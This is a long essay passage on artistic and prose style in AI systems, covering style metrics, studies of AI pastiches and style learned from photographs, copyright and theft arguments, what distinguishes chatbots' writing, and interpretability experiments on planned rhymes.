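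*Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (May, 2026) reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT had been signing imitation *New Yorker* cartoons with the names of real cartoonists. One carried Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER". Loper signs a cartoon to show that he drew it, whereas the image generator probably adds a signature only because such pictures usually have one in the corner.

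### How researchers measure style

Sobel, whose article on style opens with Mengert's case, finds the resemblance between Mengert's drawings and the model's "striking", but Mengert saw little of her style in the model's pictures. Researchers have tried to measure such resemblances numerically instead of relying on impressions.

They start with a neural network that turns each picture into a long list of numbers. They then compare two lists, a and b, by the angle between them:

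similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of list a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Some researchers report a distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity.

The score depends on which features the network has learned to detect. In 2024 Somepalli and colleagues introduced the Contrastive Style Descriptor, or CSD, to measure style specifically. They trained a network on pictures with style labels, such as the names of artists and movements, so that pictures with the same label got similar lists of numbers and pictures with different labels got dissimilar ones. A network trained this way can use anything that helps tell the labels apart, including subject matter. If a painter mostly painted ballet dancers, another picture of dancers may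 score as more similar to that painter's work for that reason alone. A preferred subject can be part of a style, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. Sobel, for example, mentions a painter known for women in cafés.

An older kind of measure is designed to ignore where things are in a picture. Part of a network might respond to short vertical strokes, for instance, and produce a number for each region of the canvas. The measure keeps only the average of these numbers and their standard deviation, which is how widely they vary. If four regions give 8, 8, 0 and 0 in one picture and 0, 8, 0 and 8 in another, the average and standard deviation are both 4 in each picture, so the measure can't distinguish them. It captures texture and color well but can't detect that an imitator has put everything in the wrong place.

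Scores of this kind don't show why two pictures are alike. A forgery, a coincidental likeness and a new work by the same artist could all get the same score.

### Twelve artists grade their imitations

Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), in *The Art That Poses Back*, compared several measures with the artists' own judgment. Twelve artists from five European countries each contributed three works, including paintings, drawings, sculptures and installations. For each of the 36 works, the researchers had ChatGPT make two pastiches, new pictures in the spirit, technique and style of the original. They then used five networks to calculate the distance between each original and its pastiches.

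| What the network mainly picks up | Average distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Texture and color | 0.063 |
| Concept or subject | 0.197 |
| Type of art | 0.454 |
| Fine visual detail | 0.463 |
| Overall perceptual impression | 0.674 |

The researchers conclude that ChatGPT reproduces texture and color very well but fails to reproduce composition. But their prompt asked for a "different composition and concept", so some of the distance comes from ChatGPT following instructions. The five averages are also hard to compare because each network has its own typical range. The paper doesn't give the usual distance between two works by the same artist or between works by different artists, and readers would need both to judge whether 0.454 is large.

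The artists' verdicts are easier to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the pastiches 3.58 on average for how far they recognized their own artistic language, and 4.83 for aesthetic or artistic value. The British artist Tom Chamberlain, who builds up a surface by drawing, erasing and redrawing marks, compared the results to paraphrase and said they made him want "more hand, more touch". The Romanian artist Ion Grigorescu had deliberately made a painting look unfinished, but ChatGPT filled its pastiche with polished detail. Its works reminded him of the Munich Academy in 1900, and he wondered who had taught it to paint.

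Dinu and colleagues point out that a grade of 3.58 converts to a distance of 0.642, close to the perceptual network's score. This agreement is probably a coincidence. By the same conversion, the lowest possible grade, 1 for "not at all", becomes a distance of 0.9, and nothing about the network's scale corresponds to that. Their broader recommendation to report several measures instead of one is sensible.

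The artists knew they were grading a machine's imitations of their work, which may have made them harsher. They also knew better than anyone what they had been trying to do. Other viewers are easier to satisfy. In one study that Leitch and Chen cite, people identified machine-made artworks correctly only 56 percent of the time. But someone who thinks a human made a picture may still not think it was made by Chamberlain.

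### Teaching a style to a model that had seen almost no art

Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a lot of art before Kalu fine-tuned it on Mengert's drawings. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) estimates that more than 190 million of the pictures used to train one version, about a third of the total, contained artwork. The researchers wanted to know whether a model needs this earlier training on art to learn an artist's style.

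Ren and colleagues trained a new image generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on about nine million photographs. To keep art out, they removed pictures whose captions mentioned it, then pictures that a second network rated as close to art-related words. When they checked 10,000 of the remaining photographs by hand, they found no paintings, but about 70 contained other art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. Most image generators process prompts with a network trained on pictures and captions together. Ren and colleagues used one trained only on text, which may have included descriptions of Picasso's work but none of his pictures.

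They then chose 17 well-known artists and gave the model between 9 and 50 paintings by each. They didn't retrain the whole model but added a small set of adjustable weights, which they call an art adapter. The penalty in this second stage of training had two parts:

L = L_style + 50 · L_content

The first part is the usual error in estimating the noise added to a painting whose caption includes "in the style of V* art", where V* stands for the artist. The second measures how much the adapted model's estimates differ from the original model's when the caption lacks that phrase. Training can therefore change how the model draws when someone asks for the style, but the second part penalizes changes to its other pictures.

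The adapted model's pictures looked much like the artists' work. Shown three real paintings by an artist, people preferred the adapted model's picture to one from Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name in 76 percent of comparisons. Its CSD score was also higher, at 0.34 compared with 0.22. But a method that used both example paintings and Stable Diffusion's prior training on art scored 0.47, and people preferred its pictures to the adapted model's in more than two thirds of comparisons. Training on a lot of art therefore helps, though a model can learn a recognizable style without it. When real paintings were among the choices, people picked the adapted model's picture only 17.5 percent of the time.

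Ren and colleagues also estimated which training pictures had most influenced particular outputs. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all Picassos. For pictures in the style of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top five were all photographs, so even a distinctly Matisse-like picture may get much of its content from photographs of ordinary scenes.

This suggests that a machine can imitate an artist without first absorbing the history of art. It also suggests that the imitation derives from that artist's works, because the model couldn't draw like Matisse until the researchers gave it some of his paintings. A company could therefore build a generator without using living artists' work and add only the styles of those who agreed. But if a few dozen pictures are enough to imitate a style, leaving an artist out of the original training data offers little protection against someone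 like Kalu.

### Styles from photographs alone

Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, went further and used no paintings at any stage. Their first method has a network that looks at a photograph and chooses brushstrokes, and a program that paints them. A second network sees only the painting and tries to reconstruct the photograph. The training penalty combines two errors:

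penalty = (difference between reconstruction and photograph) + β · (difference between painting and photograph)

The first term rewards a painting that preserves enough information for the second network to identify what it shows, even if the painting doesn't look like the photograph. The second term, weighted by β, pulls the painting back towards the photograph's appearance. Without that term, the painting network reversed light and dark about half the time, because the second network could learn to reverse them back. The researchers also limited how much the painting network could specify, so it couldn't paint every pixel. It had to convey a pigeon or a dandelion in few strokes, and the style is the way of painting that resulted.

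In their second method, a program transfers colors and textures from an "inspiration" photograph to another photograph, then paints the result. Different inspiration photographs lead to different painting styles.

Abrahamsen and Yao describe this as objective proof that their model does not plagiarize human styles. It does prove that these styles came from no artwork in the training data, which refutes the claim that machine style is always derived from existing art. People still contributed a lot. They chose to simulate a paintbrush, and they decided that a good painting should be simple but recognizable, an idea they partly took from the art historian Ernst Gombrich. The paper offers examples as a proof of concept and doesn't test whether viewers find the styles new or interesting. It also doesn't explain the origin of ChatGPT's Ghibli pictures, which depend on Ghibli's look even if other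 programs can invent styles.

### "You can't copyright style"

Kalu's legal defense was a slogan that many supporters of image generators repeat. It relies on the idea–expression distinction, the rule that copyright protects a work's particular expression but not its ideas. Under that rule, anyone may use a style if it is only an idea.

Sobel thinks the slogan that copyright never protects style is meaningless at best and more likely wrong. The word "style" can refer to a whole genre, to one artist's manner or to the character of a single picture. Nobody can own a genre, and an American court has rejected a claim to own the anime style. But in the narrower senses, a style consists of many choices about line, color, viewpoint and detail. Copyright can protect an original combination of these choices even if it protects none of them separately. People who repeat the slogan often use "style"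 to mean whatever the courts leave unprotected, which makes the slogan true by definition but doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular picture infringes.

His main example is a ruling from 1987. Saul Steinberg had drawn a *New Yorker* cover on which Manhattan fills the foreground and the rest of the world is tiny. A film company imitated it on a poster showing the view in the opposite direction. The judge ruled for Steinberg and called style "one ingredient" of expression. He pointed to the sketchy, whimsical drawing, the handwritten lettering, the treatment of the horizon and the sparse detail in distant objects.

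The poster also shared the cover's basic concept, a bird's-eye view across the edge of Manhattan to the world beyond, so the ruling doesn't show that style alone is enough. Mengert would have a harder case than Steinberg because the model's pictures have different compositions from hers. She would also normally have to show that a picture was too similar to a specific drawing, not to her work as a whole.

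Sobel argues that courts sometimes relax that second requirement. One court stopped Honda from showing a commercial whose hero resembled James Bond, a character developed over sixteen films, without finding the commercial substantially similar to any one film. Courts do this most clearly for fictional characters, so the same reasoning would probably help Studio Ghibli more against a picture of Totoro than against a wedding photograph redrawn with soft colors and round faces.

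Judges find such cases difficult because the usual American tests require two conflicting tasks. Judges must break the works down into elements, often with experts' help, and also consider how the works as a whole strike an ordinary viewer. Style is an overall effect of many small choices, and a court that separates those choices may be left with a list of techniques that anyone can use. A CSD score couldn't settle such a case, since it doesn't separate an illustrator's original choices from conventions she shares with hundreds of others. Sobel only describes current law, and he says there are powerful arguments for protecting less.

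Like the artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the owners of the 32 drawings could also object to the copying that Kalu did for training, even if no output infringed. He might rely on fair use, but his purpose would make that harder. An expert quoted in GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons* says that a model designed and marketed to imitate one creator could do much more damage to that creator's market. Market harm is one of the four fair use factors.

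### Whether AI art is theft

Making an AI picture can be lawful and still wrong the artist. In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze, of Cornell University, defends the moral charge, made by many artists, that AI art is theft. Goetze first sets aside several meanings of "theft". Scraping pictures from the web isn't a heist, because the artists still have their originals. It also isn't mainly plagiarism by copying, because image generators rarely reproduce a training picture.

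Taking an artist's style comes closer to theft. Users of the first Stable Diffusion found that adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to a prompt produced better fantasy scenes, and he reported a drop in interest in his commissioned work. But art students also imitate the artists they admire. Goetze concludes that style theft is common, but that this would not show that every use of an image generator involves theft.

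The charge that Goetze does defend is theft of labor. The argument adapts the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke's account of property:

1. People own themselves, and therefore their labor.
2. By working on materials that they are entitled to use, they come to own what they make.
3. Artists make pictures from materials open to everyone, such as techniques, stories and ideas, so they own the pictures.
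4. Developers take those pictures without permission and use them to build a product.

Goetze compares the developer to someone who steals a farmer's grain and bakes a cake with it. The baking is real work, but it doesn't give the thief a right to the grain.

The obvious reply is that artists have always taken from one another. A painter who studies Rutkowski's dragons and then paints her own has also used his work without asking. An argument that makes her a thief is too broad, so its defenders need to explain why a developer is different.

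Goetze's first answer is about consent. Artists who post their pictures online know that other artists will learn from them, and most consider this a good thing. They had no such understanding with companies that collect billions of pictures to train a model. Similarly, people who share information with their friends on Facebook don't, by doing so, agree to let advertisers use it. Goetze argues that anyone who wants to use people's work or information in a way not covered by a shared expectation has to ask them first.

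That principle seems too broad. An art historian who counts the colors in thousands of online paintings also uses them in a way the painters never expected, but few people would call her a thief, probably because she does the painters no harm. This leads to Goetze's second answer.

This answer is that an image generator draws on its entire training set, while a painter draws on a limited number of works at a time and paints slowly. The generator can produce pictures fast enough to take work from the people who made that set. Locke allowed people to take from what is common to all only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Copying a picture doesn't use it up, but Goetze applies Locke's condition to opportunities. Image generators take paid work away from artists, many of whom are already poorly paid, while the profits go to large technology companies. Goetze thinks royalties would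 not fully solve this because the artists would still lose their jobs.

The point about scale is a good reason to treat a developer differently from a painter, but it doesn't show that the developer is stealing. Ren and colleagues' experiment suggests that a company could train a generator only on photographs it had taken itself and paintings by artists who had agreed. If a company did this, illustrators might lose just as much work, although nobody had taken anything from them. Kalu used Mengert's drawings without her permission, whether or not Mengert ever lost a commission. A licensing agreement could settle Mengert's complaint about consent without addressing the complaint illustrators as a group have about their livelihoods.

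### What the objections assume about the machine

Goetze says that image generators have no experience, desires or creativity, but the argument about theft doesn't rely on this. In a footnote, Goetze explicitly sets aside differences between machine and human cognition. Even if Stable Diffusion learned from pictures the way an art student does, artists would not have agreed to teach a student who could then produce millions of pictures for other people, and they could still lose the same commissions.

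The legal question doesn't depend on it either. A court comparing a picture with a Steinberg cover would reach the same result whether a machine or a person made it. Kalu's comparison with recalling a memory wouldn't help him even if it were accurate, because knowing songs by heart doesn't entitle a singer to publish them.

Mengert's complaint that the model didn't make her decisions is about how the pictures were made. But it would apply equally to a human imitator who had mastered her brush textures and missed what she was trying to do with a character.

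Some people argue that generated pictures can't be art because a mere mechanism made them, without creative thought. This common argument does depend on the mental description being false. Goetze is wary of the argument and quotes an anonymous critic who used it in 1865 to argue that photography was not a fine art.

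## A chatbot's recognizable prose and whether it is a style of its own

ChatGPT answers ordinary questions in a manner that nobody requested, so its prose is a better candidate for a style of its own than its Ghibli pictures, whose style users asked for. Regular users often think they can recognize this prose by its bulleted lists, cheerful openings or words such as "delve".

### Telling the models apart

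Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether the models behind five chatbots write differently. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek the same prompts and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model to identify which model wrote a text, then tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

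The researchers wanted to find out what makes a model's replies identifiable, so they altered the replies in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What remained of the replies | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1 |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1 |
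| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8 |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1 |

Scrambling the word order made little difference, so word choice accounts for much of what distinguishes the models. ChatGPT favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the" and "and" less often than the others.

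Word choice can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier still did well after another model had reworded everything. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' replies also differ in meaning. But a paraphrase or translation usually keeps the length of a reply and the order of its points, so the classifier may have relied partly on structure. Summaries remove most of that structure, and accuracy fell much further on them, though it stayed well above chance.

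Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, obtained a similar result with newer models from eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Their classifier was right 81.4 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent for guessing, and 71.9 percent after a full paraphrase. When they also stripped the paraphrases of formatting, punctuation, capitals and the opening and closing words, it was still right 55.9 percent of the time. Because the researchers used a simpler classifier, far fewer replies and more candidates, these figures don't show that models have become more alike since 2025. Closely related models were harder to tell apart, with accuracy between 61 and 72 percent for pairs of Llama models, against 50 percent for guessing.

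A classifier can identify a model's writing even if the model has no real style, just as detectives used to identify typewriters by a crooked letter. Modarres and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could tell apart models that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. Some of a model's recognizable traits may be accidents of this kind, but others have causes that researchers can trace.

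### Which stage of training produces the habits

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first train a base model on existing text, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. After that, they use people's ratings for preference training.

Base models already differ from one another. Sun and colleagues could tell four of them apart 87.3 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent, and could tell the finished versions apart 96.3 percent of the time. From formatting alone, they could do so 38.5 percent of the time for the base models and 77.7 percent for the finished versions. The habit of answering in headings and bullet points therefore seems to come mostly from the later stages of training. The comparison is rough because the base models received different prompts.

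The same researchers also fine-tuned two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, where guessing gives 50. They then fine-tuned two copies of another base model, Qwen, one on replies from Llama and the other on replies from Gemma. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 percent of the time. In these experiments, the fine-tuning examples affected a model's recognizable voice more than the human text it had learned from first.

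Ratings probably explain some of the words that chatbots overuse. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward had a base version and a finished version of Llama continue thousands of medical abstracts from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the finished model used it 51.4 times. For the verb "underscore", the figures were 4.3 and 124.9. The finished model had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison alone can't show that ratings were responsible.

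Juzek and Ward therefore imitated the rating process. They recruited 400 people in Africa and Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, and showed them pairs of abstracts with the same content. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words that the finished Llama favored. After the researchers excluded careless participants, the rest had chosen that abstract 52.4 percent of the time. Nobody could detect so slight a preference from a single rating, but preference training can combine a very large number of ratings. The experiment shows that such raters have this preference, but not whether it is strong enough to produce the habit, because nobody trained a model on their ratings. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) also attributes the overuse of sentences that reject one description before offering a better one to ratings, but acknowledges that this is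 an inference.

Later training also narrows a model's range. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had one model continue short stories from *The New Yorker* at four stages of its training. The base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. After fine-tuning on examples, it varied 0.84 times as much as the human authors', and after preference training about half as much. The researchers write that the model "converges on a single voice". Part of the first drop may be due to a difference in prompts, since the base model received only the opening of each story and the later versions also received an instruction.

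Models don't all lose variety in their output at the same stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two versions of a model that went through the same three later stages with different data. The two versions lost variety at different points.

### The character a developer writes

Developers also shape a chatbot's personality on purpose. Lambert calls this practice character training in *Lecture 13* of a course on these methods. Developers write down what the chatbot should be like and reward replies that fit, but the resulting personality can include traits they never wrote down.

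ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions described a playful, wise mentor who was enthusiastic about science, and OpenAI used a reward in training to encourage that manner. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and that the model began to put these creatures into its metaphors. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest.

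The habit then spread to replies without the Nerdy instructions, where goblins became more common by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused the model's own replies as examples for further training. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and told its coding assistant to avoid mentioning goblins.

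### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests, which one might not expect if every chatbot had a style of its own. They gave 25 models 100 such requests, 50 times each, and scored the similarity of the answers with the kind of measure researchers use to compare pictures. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly answered that time is a river.

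Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity scores look high only when compared with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.1. Two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, as when one calls time a river and the other calls it a thief, because both are still metaphors about time. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as such pairs, so some of the sameness is real. The river also appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 other models. Humans have used that metaphor since at least Heraclitus. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, because neither team has a reliable set of them.

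A single similarity score also mixes what an answer says with how it says it. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, separated the two by comparing 18 models on 25 measures. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

Here D_intra is the average difference between two replies by the same model to the same prompt, D_inter is the average difference between replies by different models to the same prompt, and D_random is the average difference between replies picked at random. N is 1 if different models' replies to a prompt differ no more than one model's replies do, and 0 if they differ as much as replies picked at random.

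For overall meaning, the three differences were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, giving an N of about 0.91. For how replies open, they were 0.068, 0.324 and 0.357, giving an N of about 0.11. Closing lines, headings and vocabulary richness also varied strongly between models. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". They also compared five families of fairly small models from 2024 to 2026. On most of the measures that changed, each model's replies became more like one another and less like those of other models.

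So the Hivemind finding and the classifier results are compatible, just as ten reporters at the same football match may all lead with the winning goal and still write recognizably different prose. But what an artist chooses to show can also be part of a style. *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals* (Hopkins and Riggle, 2021) gives the example of the painter Corot, whose many cloudy skies express his interest in the quiet beauty of ordinary days. Chatbots seem much less distinctive in their choice of ideas than in their wording.

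### What philosophers require of a style

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's condition for having a style is the easiest for a chatbot to meet. In his account, a style is a set of features that mark works as characteristic of a maker, period or place, and having one doesn't depend on the maker's psychology. He excluded some identifying features, such as a signature, which shows who painted a picture but isn't part of its style. A typewriter's crooked letter isn't part of a text's style either. Even without such marks, a chatbot's tone, vocabulary and way of organizing an answer are characteristic enough to meet his condition. In the words of *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), models "have no ego but do have training-time stylistic regularities".

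Some art historians think an account like this leaves out too much. *Creativity and Style in GAN and AI Art* (Berryman, 2024) discusses an image generator whose makers claimed it created original styles. Berryman objects that explaining artistic development by style alone revives a formalist view of art history, which focuses on how works look and neglects why people made them.

Richard Wollheim required more than Goodman did. He held that an artist's individual style must be psychologically real, meaning that something in the artist's mind explains the features of the work. Something in a chatbot's weights explains its prose, since changing the training changes the prose. But a lasting cause inside a machine isn't necessarily psychological. Whether a chatbot meets Wollheim's condition is undecided and depends partly on whether a trained character can count as a personality.

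Jenefer Robinson, who followed Wollheim, centered her account on personality. She described style as the expression of attitudes, interests and lasting traits, such as kindness or openness, that appear to be the author's own. The traits need only appear to be the author's, since Tolstoy, who was arguably quarrelsome and intolerant, wrote *Anna Karenina* with great compassion. Robinson concluded that the relevant personality is the one the work implies. A chatbot can easily meet that condition, because its replies can imply an eager, patient helper whether or not one exists. But Hopkins and Riggle point out that a merely implied personality no longer meets Wollheim's requirements.

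Suppose a style of its own requires an actual personality. If personality traits are lasting dispositions to act in certain ways, a chatbot's trained character could reasonably count as a personality, since it persists across conversations and causes the features by which readers recognize the prose. But users could select ChatGPT's Nerdy personality from a menu, which is more like giving an actor a part. Mentions of goblins did spread from that personality to the rest of ChatGPT's replies, but the spread of a word is poor evidence for the spread of a trait. Better evidence would be a character that affected more than wording. For example, a chatbot trained to sound careful might also check its work more often when it writes code. I would leave the question open until researchers know how much trained characters affect behavior beyond wording.

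Hopkins and Riggle tie style to the ideals an artist has for her work, such as making it calm, wild or clean. Unlike a personality trait, an ideal sets a standard that the artist can fail to meet. They imagine a student of El Greco who has learned to paint clouds exactly as El Greco did but has no artistic reason for painting them that way. The clouds are part of El Greco's style but not the student's, because the student paints them that way only as a result of training.

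A chatbot's "nuanced" and its goblins look very much like the student's clouds, so on present evidence a chatbot fails this condition. Its training alone doesn't settle the matter, since people also acquire ideals through training, and Hopkins and Riggle allow that an artist may discover her ideals only while she works. But we lack evidence that the model holds its prose to a standard of its own. A chatbot can say that it values brevity and can shorten a draft on request, but it would also lengthen the draft if a user asked. To count as having ideals, it would need something like intentions, and its prose alone can't show whether it has them.

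### Whether the style belongs to the developer

A skeptic can accept that the prose has a style and still deny that the style is the chatbot's. On this view, it belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic, whose employees chose the examples, hired the raters and wrote the chatbot's character. *Art in the Time of AI* defends a similar position about generated images, arguing that human intention gives meaning to the images' imitation of past styles. Hopkins and Riggle distinguish whether a work is in a certain style, which depends largely on its features, from whose style it is, which probably depends on the history of who created or developed it.

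A chatbot's recognizable prose can be compared to a magazine's house style. Editors write rules, choose contributors and revise what they send in, and regular readers come to recognize the result. The style is the editors' achievement, and nobody concludes from it that the magazine has a mind. Such a style can also be measurable. In Li and colleagues' data, stories from *The New Yorker* were clearly separate from two collections of amateur and workshop fiction, although many different people wrote them. Professional fiction from other magazines might have been just as separate. OpenAI acted much like a magazine editor when it wrote the Nerdy personality, rewarded replies that fitted it and later withdrew the personality.

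The comparison works less well for the goblins. An editor can usually explain why the magazine spells a word in a certain way, whereas OpenAI had to investigate its own product to learn where a habit came from. Probably nobody at Meta wanted Llama to write "nuanced" 80 times as often, either. The companies caused these habits without intending to, so the habits are hardly their artistic achievement. They are more like an accent, which speakers pick up without trying and get no artistic credit for, even though it is their own.

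House style also differs from a chatbot's style in that a magazine contributor usually has a style of her own, which readers can find in her books. Without the later training, a chatbot is only a base model, which in the story experiment wrote in a far wider range of styles than the human authors. The later training therefore had no single style to cover up.

Sometimes a chatbot's style may not come from its own developer. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on replies from several models, but not Grok, and it then attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. The classifier had to choose one of the models it knew, so this shows only that ChatGPT was the closest match, and the resemblance could have several causes. But the team's fine-tuning experiments show that one model can acquire another's style by training on its replies. If a company trained a chatbot that way, the resulting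 style would be copied from another model and would not be the chatbot's own.

A company's ownership of the style features it chose has practical consequences. Lambert reports that when OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users were upset at losing its personality, and the company restored it for paying customers within about a day. In February 2026 OpenAI moved to retire it for good. A novelist whose publisher drops her can still write in her style for someone else, but GPT-4o could do that only if OpenAI let another company run it.

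## A rhyme planned in advance and whether a model has ideas

A chatbot's finished prose can't show whether the model planned it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for planning inside one of the company's own models. They used rhyming couplets because a planned rhyme would be easy to recognize. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

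A program that produces one token at a time could write this rhyme in two ways. It could improvise, writing a line about hunger and finding a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads up to it. The couplet would read the same either way. The researchers expected the model to improvise.

### Finding the word before the line

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. These numbers are hard to read directly, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of Claude's calculations with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature responds to the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled.

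The researchers then worked backwards from the final word, "rabbit", to find the features that had contributed to it. Some important ones were active at the line break after "grab it", before the model had produced any of the second line. The end of the first line had activated features for its rhyming sound, and these had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

The second network imitates Claude imperfectly, so a trail through it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested the hypothesis by changing the activations in Claude itself.

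### Changing the planned word

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed to suit the new ending. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features had promoted other features that are active before comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". The line ending in "habit" doesn't need "like", because hunger can simply be a habit.

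The researchers also injected words that had nothing to do with the poem. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature switched on, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70 percent of the time. The researchers tried the intervention at every token of the carrot couplet, and it affected the last word only at the line break.

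The 70 percent measures how often Claude ends the line with an inserted word, not how often it plans a rhyme unaided. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed the planning in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

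Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test on a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. They trained one copy of the model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

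This worked about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions also contain invented details. The one for this couplet mentions somebody in a white jacket painting in the summer, so it can't be read as a transcript of what the model was thinking.

### The same test on other models

Anthropic ran both experiments, and outsiders can't repeat them because Claude's weights are private. Several teams have run similar tests on models whose weights anyone can download.

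Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 of them. They collected lines of verse ending in ten different rhyme sounds and averaged a model's activations at the end of the lines for each sound. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they added this to its activations at the end of the first line:

steering = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

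After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward a new rhyme sound, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the middle of such a line prepares for its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model supply a new last word. The model completed steered lines with the new rhyme sound about as often as it completed ordinary lines with the original one.

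Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal in language models. But in most of the 23 models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there may do little more than change which word the model tries to rhyme with, and the model might not choose a rhyme until it needs one. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models.

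A model can also represent the coming rhyme at the line break without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break. The classifiers worked well in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts in Gemma 3 27B, but had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models was very large.

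*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defends a stricter definition of planning, under which the planned word must also shape what comes before it. Ameisen works at Anthropic and took part in the original experiment. When completing "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" once it has processed "Texas", but it would write "is" anyway, so this doesn't count as planning. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", however, has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Only the largest of the five models they examined, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose the right article.

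The Qwen models did less well on couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme in the larger models, but the new second line prepared for the new rhyme no better than the old line did. Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen 3 models and reached a more favorable conclusion. The two teams measured preparation differently. One hid the first line when it asked the model for a last word, while the other left the line in place and kept steering the model.

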